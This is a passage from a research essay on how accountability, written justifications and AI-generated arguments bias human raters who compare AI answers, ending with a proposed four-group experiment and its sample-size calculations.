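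Written reasons also don't reliably reveal motives. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used an AI model to classify the raters' justifications. By its count, 90.1% mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, such as helpfulness, while 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned things like agreement with the user. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their guidance had worked, but a rater told to concentrate on substance may write about substance even if she chose an answer for its style.

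Reasons carry information that grades lose. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 12,600 judgements of AI answers, each with a written explanation. Five raters disagreed about whether one answer had left out major or minor information, but several had noticed the same omission. The researchers had an AI model use a fixed rubric to turn each grade and explanation into a score out of 100. A developer could use the same method to find a rater who graded Venus as the better answer but wrote that Mercury might be closer to Earth on average. This would require the rater to feel free to admit her doubt, which is least likely when she expects to defend the grade.

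Demanding more structure can also backfire. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people judged legal work that the researchers had produced at different levels of quality. Raters identified the better work more reliably with simple comparisons than with detailed scoring sheets, and took less time (a median of 1.92 minutes versus 4.73). Even so, raters making comparisons preferred the better version only 66.9% of the time, and about two thirds of their advantage over chance was associated with length.

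### When only one choice costs extra work

Having to give reasons can bias people's choices even when they don't fear blame, if one option takes more work to justify. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as AI output but had planted errors in some of them. Half of the participants only had to say whether each figure was correct, while the other half also had to enter the right figure whenever they reported an error.

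People who had to supply corrections reported fewer errors. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. That small gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds, attitudes to AI and time on the task. The drop in reported errors remained, and the researchers describe it as a weak tendency to save effort.

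A firm that asked raters to explain their choices only when they disagreed with the majority, or with an AI judge, would likewise add work only for dissenters. The HelpSteer3 rule asks for 10 to 50 words whichever answer wins, but one choice can still take longer to justify than the other. A rater who picks Venus can write her sentence from memory, while one who picks Mercury has to find the distances first. If the firm pays per comparison, the rater who picks Venus earns more per minute.

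Some mistakes in this experiment did not come from a lack of effort. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference. Raters may also fail to choose Mercury because they lack the relevant knowledge.

### Answers that supply the rater's defence

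A rater who must write 50 words of justification can borrow the reasons that usually come with an AI answer. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review of research on people working with AI, notes that an AI system's explanations can help people justify their own decisions. It also cites evidence that explanations make people accept recommendations whether or not the recommendations are correct.

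*Arguments that Alter Minds* measures how far such reasons can change people's ratings of an answer. The table adds whether the answer was right, which the earlier comparison of arguments for and against an answer left out. It covers questions about social situations and general common sense. People rated one answer at a time, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

| Argument shown with the answer | Social: correct answer | Social: wrong answer | General: correct answer | General: wrong answer |
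|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For it | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against it | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

A supporting argument raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point and lowered those of correct ones, shrinking the gap between them from nearly two points to about one. The researchers suspect that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. Part of the change may be ordinary drift towards the middle, since different people gave the ratings without arguments in an earlier study. Drift can't explain all of it, though, because arguments against the wrong answers lowered their already low ratings further.

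The arguments could be weak. On a question about where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, GPT-4o argued against the correct answer, a bedroom, by calling it "a communal space shared with others in many households".

In these common-sense questions, the correct answer is the conventional one and the wrong answers are odd. The supporting arguments therefore helped unusual answers, which suggests they could also help a correct but surprising answer like Mercury. But the unusual answers they helped were wrong. An AI system that argues well for everything it writes would give raters a way to justify choosing a surprising answer, whether it was correct or invented.

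The difference must depend on whether the rater can check the reasons. If the Mercury answer gives both average distances and names an astronomical source, she and her reviewer can each confirm them in a minute. An invented claim with an invented source would fail the same check. "Venus is our nearest neighbour" is harder to catch, because Venus does come closer to Earth than any other planet, and a quick search will seem to confirm the claim. A rater who checks only whether each answer's statements are true may still choose the wrong answer.

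Showing a rater arguments for both answers might help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested ways of helping people judge an AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. In one of their two studies, seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong. But none of the methods gave an overall advantage, so a firm should probably use two-sided arguments only for questions where it suspects a familiar mistake. The review *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* recommends that people form their own judgement before seeing AI advice, because they then rely less on bad advice. On the planet question this could do harm, since a rater who wrote down her own answer first would probably write Venus.

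### The nearest tests so far

No published experiment appears to have varied whether raters expect to justify their choices between AI answers and then counted how often they picked a correct but unusual one. The closest experiment used a different task. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to sort images into categories. They made a first choice, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. All of them knew that an evaluator would help decide who got a second job at double the pay, and that the evaluator had been told to look for the most accurate workers. The evaluator saw only final accuracy for one group, but for others also saw how often the workers had switched to the AI system's answer.

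Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on their first choices but got no more of them right. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their strong track records did not remove the effect. So people passed over answers that were better on average because of how the choice would look, even though the evaluator had promised to care only about accuracy.

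Their fear was reasonable. Almog later had some of the workers evaluate others, and paid them more for picking accurate colleagues. These evaluators still marked people down for using the AI system, and three extra switches lowered a worker's evaluation slightly more than one wrong answer did. A worker who cared only about her evaluation should therefore have switched only when it made her at least 33 percentage points more likely to be right.

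*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports a companion experiment in which people also relied on the AI system less and did worse when others could observe them, although their pay depended only on accuracy. Neither experiment shows that being observed pushes people towards the conventional answer. The workers wanted to look confident in their own judgement, and a rater with the same wish might stick with Mercury. The experiments do show that having an evaluator is different from letting the evaluator see the work, since both groups in the main experiment expected evaluation.

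Older experiments with automated aids had different results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, unless they were accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance with automated systems, though pilots who already felt accountable checked more. Accountable people may follow a machine less, which would explain the results for both the students and Almog's workers, since following it less helps when the machine is often wrong and hurts when it is usually right.

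Public preference data provide further, weak evidence that management affects how boldly people rate. In HelpSteer3, raters from one firm mostly marked answers as "better" or "much better", while the multilingual raters, who worked for another firm, mostly rated answers as close to equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first firm may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, but also that the multilingual questions may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the answers.

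### Designing the missing experiment

The test needs questions whose answers experts have settled. In the target pairs, the correct answer is unusual and the wrong one is conventional, as with Mercury and Venus. In the control pairs, the conventional answer is correct. For example, if the question is which planet is largest, one answer could be Jupiter and the other Saturn, on the grounds that Saturn's rings stretch wider than Jupiter. Without control pairs, researchers couldn't distinguish a group that liked surprising answers from a group that knew more. A separate panel should confirm which answer in each pair most people would give, and a pilot should remove questions that almost everyone gets right or wrong in private.

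The researchers would write a plain and a hedged version of every answer and randomly choose which one each rater sees. Correct and wrong answers would then be hedged equally often, as would conventional and unusual ones. The two versions should match in length and amount of evidence, since raters may favour longer answers or those with more evidence. No rater should see the same question twice, as in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), where students rated some maths answers with a justification and others without.

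Each rater would join one of four groups at random:

| Group | What raters know |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Nobody will connect their choices with them, and they give no reasons |
| Written reasons | They must write a reason for each choice, but nobody will judge it |
| Review | Someone whose views they don't know will read their choices and may ask them to explain any of them |
| Known answers | The researchers will score their choices against the correct answers |

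This design separates the requirement to write from the fear of judgement. A fifth group with both would resemble commercial rating work, but the study would need a quarter more raters. All groups should have the same pay and the same access to a search engine.

Many of Simonson's students doubted his warning, so a reviewer should actually question each rater in this group about one of her choices after the first few pairs. He should show neither approval nor surprise when he asks how she decided, or she will learn what he likes. At the end, every rater should say in confidence which answer she believes is correct in a few of the pairs she has already judged, and get a small reward if she is right. A rater who chose Venus but now names Mercury fits the theory.

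### How many raters it needs

Suppose that raters in private choose the correct answer in 60% of target pairs, and that the researchers want to detect a fall to 50% under review. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of independent judgements in each group is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² = 7.84 × 49 ≈ 384.

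The first bracket reflects the two risks, the second measures how much individual judgements vary, and 0.1 is the size of the fall.

Judgements by one rater are not independent, because some people like surprises more than others. If each rater judges 20 target pairs, and any two of her judgements have a correlation of 0.1, the number of judgements needed per group rises from 384 by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 1,114. This requires 56 raters per group. The table gives the number of raters per group under other assumptions.

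| Target pairs per rater | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 73 | 108 |
| 20 | 38 | 56 | 93 |
| 40 | 29 | 48 | 85 |

At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the pairs per rater from 20 to 40 saves only eight raters, so money is better spent on recruiting more people than on tiring out a few. The right correlation is uncertain. Beck and colleagues planned their experiment with a multiplier of only 1.25, estimated from earlier work on similar tables, but questions of fact where some raters know the surprising answer could produce a higher one.

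Adding 20 control pairs brings each rater's total to 40 comparisons. Comparisons took 1.92 minutes each in *JudgmentBench*, so each rater would need about 77 minutes, and four groups of 56 raters would need about 290 hours. Paying them $15 an hour would cost roughly $4,300.

Comparing three groups with the private one gives three chances of a false positive, and dividing the 5% risk among them raises the requirement to 75 raters per group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 60% to 55%, would take 222 raters per group even without that adjustment. The researchers should also draw each rater's pairs from a pool of a few hundred, or the result could depend on the peculiarities of 20 questions.

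Raters also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between AI answers three days later and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. If we ignore ties, we would expect this figure if people picked the answer they really prefer 80% of the time. Such noise pulls every group's result towards 50%, which makes a real difference between groups look smaller, so the pilot should include some repeated pairs to measure it.

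### What each view predicts

Each view of accountability predicts its own pattern across the two kinds of pair, compared with raters in private.

| View | Group | Accuracy when the unusual answer is correct | Accuracy when the conventional answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame favours the safe answer | Review | Falls | Rises |
| An unknown audience makes people self-critical | Review | Rises | Rises |
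| Giving reasons makes people bolder | Written reasons | Rises | Falls |
| Giving reasons makes people look for evidence | Written reasons | Rises | Rises |
| Raters simply believe the wrong answer | Either | No change | No change |

McDonnell and colleagues' workers fit the fourth row on average, but an average can hide the pattern in the first row. Suppose that review lowers accuracy on target pairs from 60% to 50% and raises it on control pairs from 85% to 92%. If the conventional answer is correct for 95 questions in 100, as in the earlier example, overall accuracy rises from about 84% to 90%. The firm would conclude that its reviews work, and for most questions it would be right, but correct unusual answers would win only half of their comparisons, down from 60%.

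If raters do worse under review than in private, the group that researchers score against known answers helps to explain why. If the scored group does at least as well as the private group, raters can recognise the correct answer but expect a human reviewer not to. Scoring raters on questions with known answers would then fix the problem. If the scored group also does worse than the private group, being judged at all is the problem, perhaps because it makes people anxious. If all four groups instead do equally badly on target pairs, the raters need better sources, or the firm needs raters who know the subject.

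The experiment would also measure the effect of hedging separately. If a hedge protects the rater from criticism, raters under review should choose hedged answers more often, whichever answer is correct. Raters in the group with known answers should choose them less often if they consider whether "probably Mercury" is any less correct than "Mercury" and pick the hedged answer only when it is right. Half of the 40 pairs would compare a hedged answer with a plain one, so with the same 56 raters the experiment could also detect a shift of about ten points in either direction.
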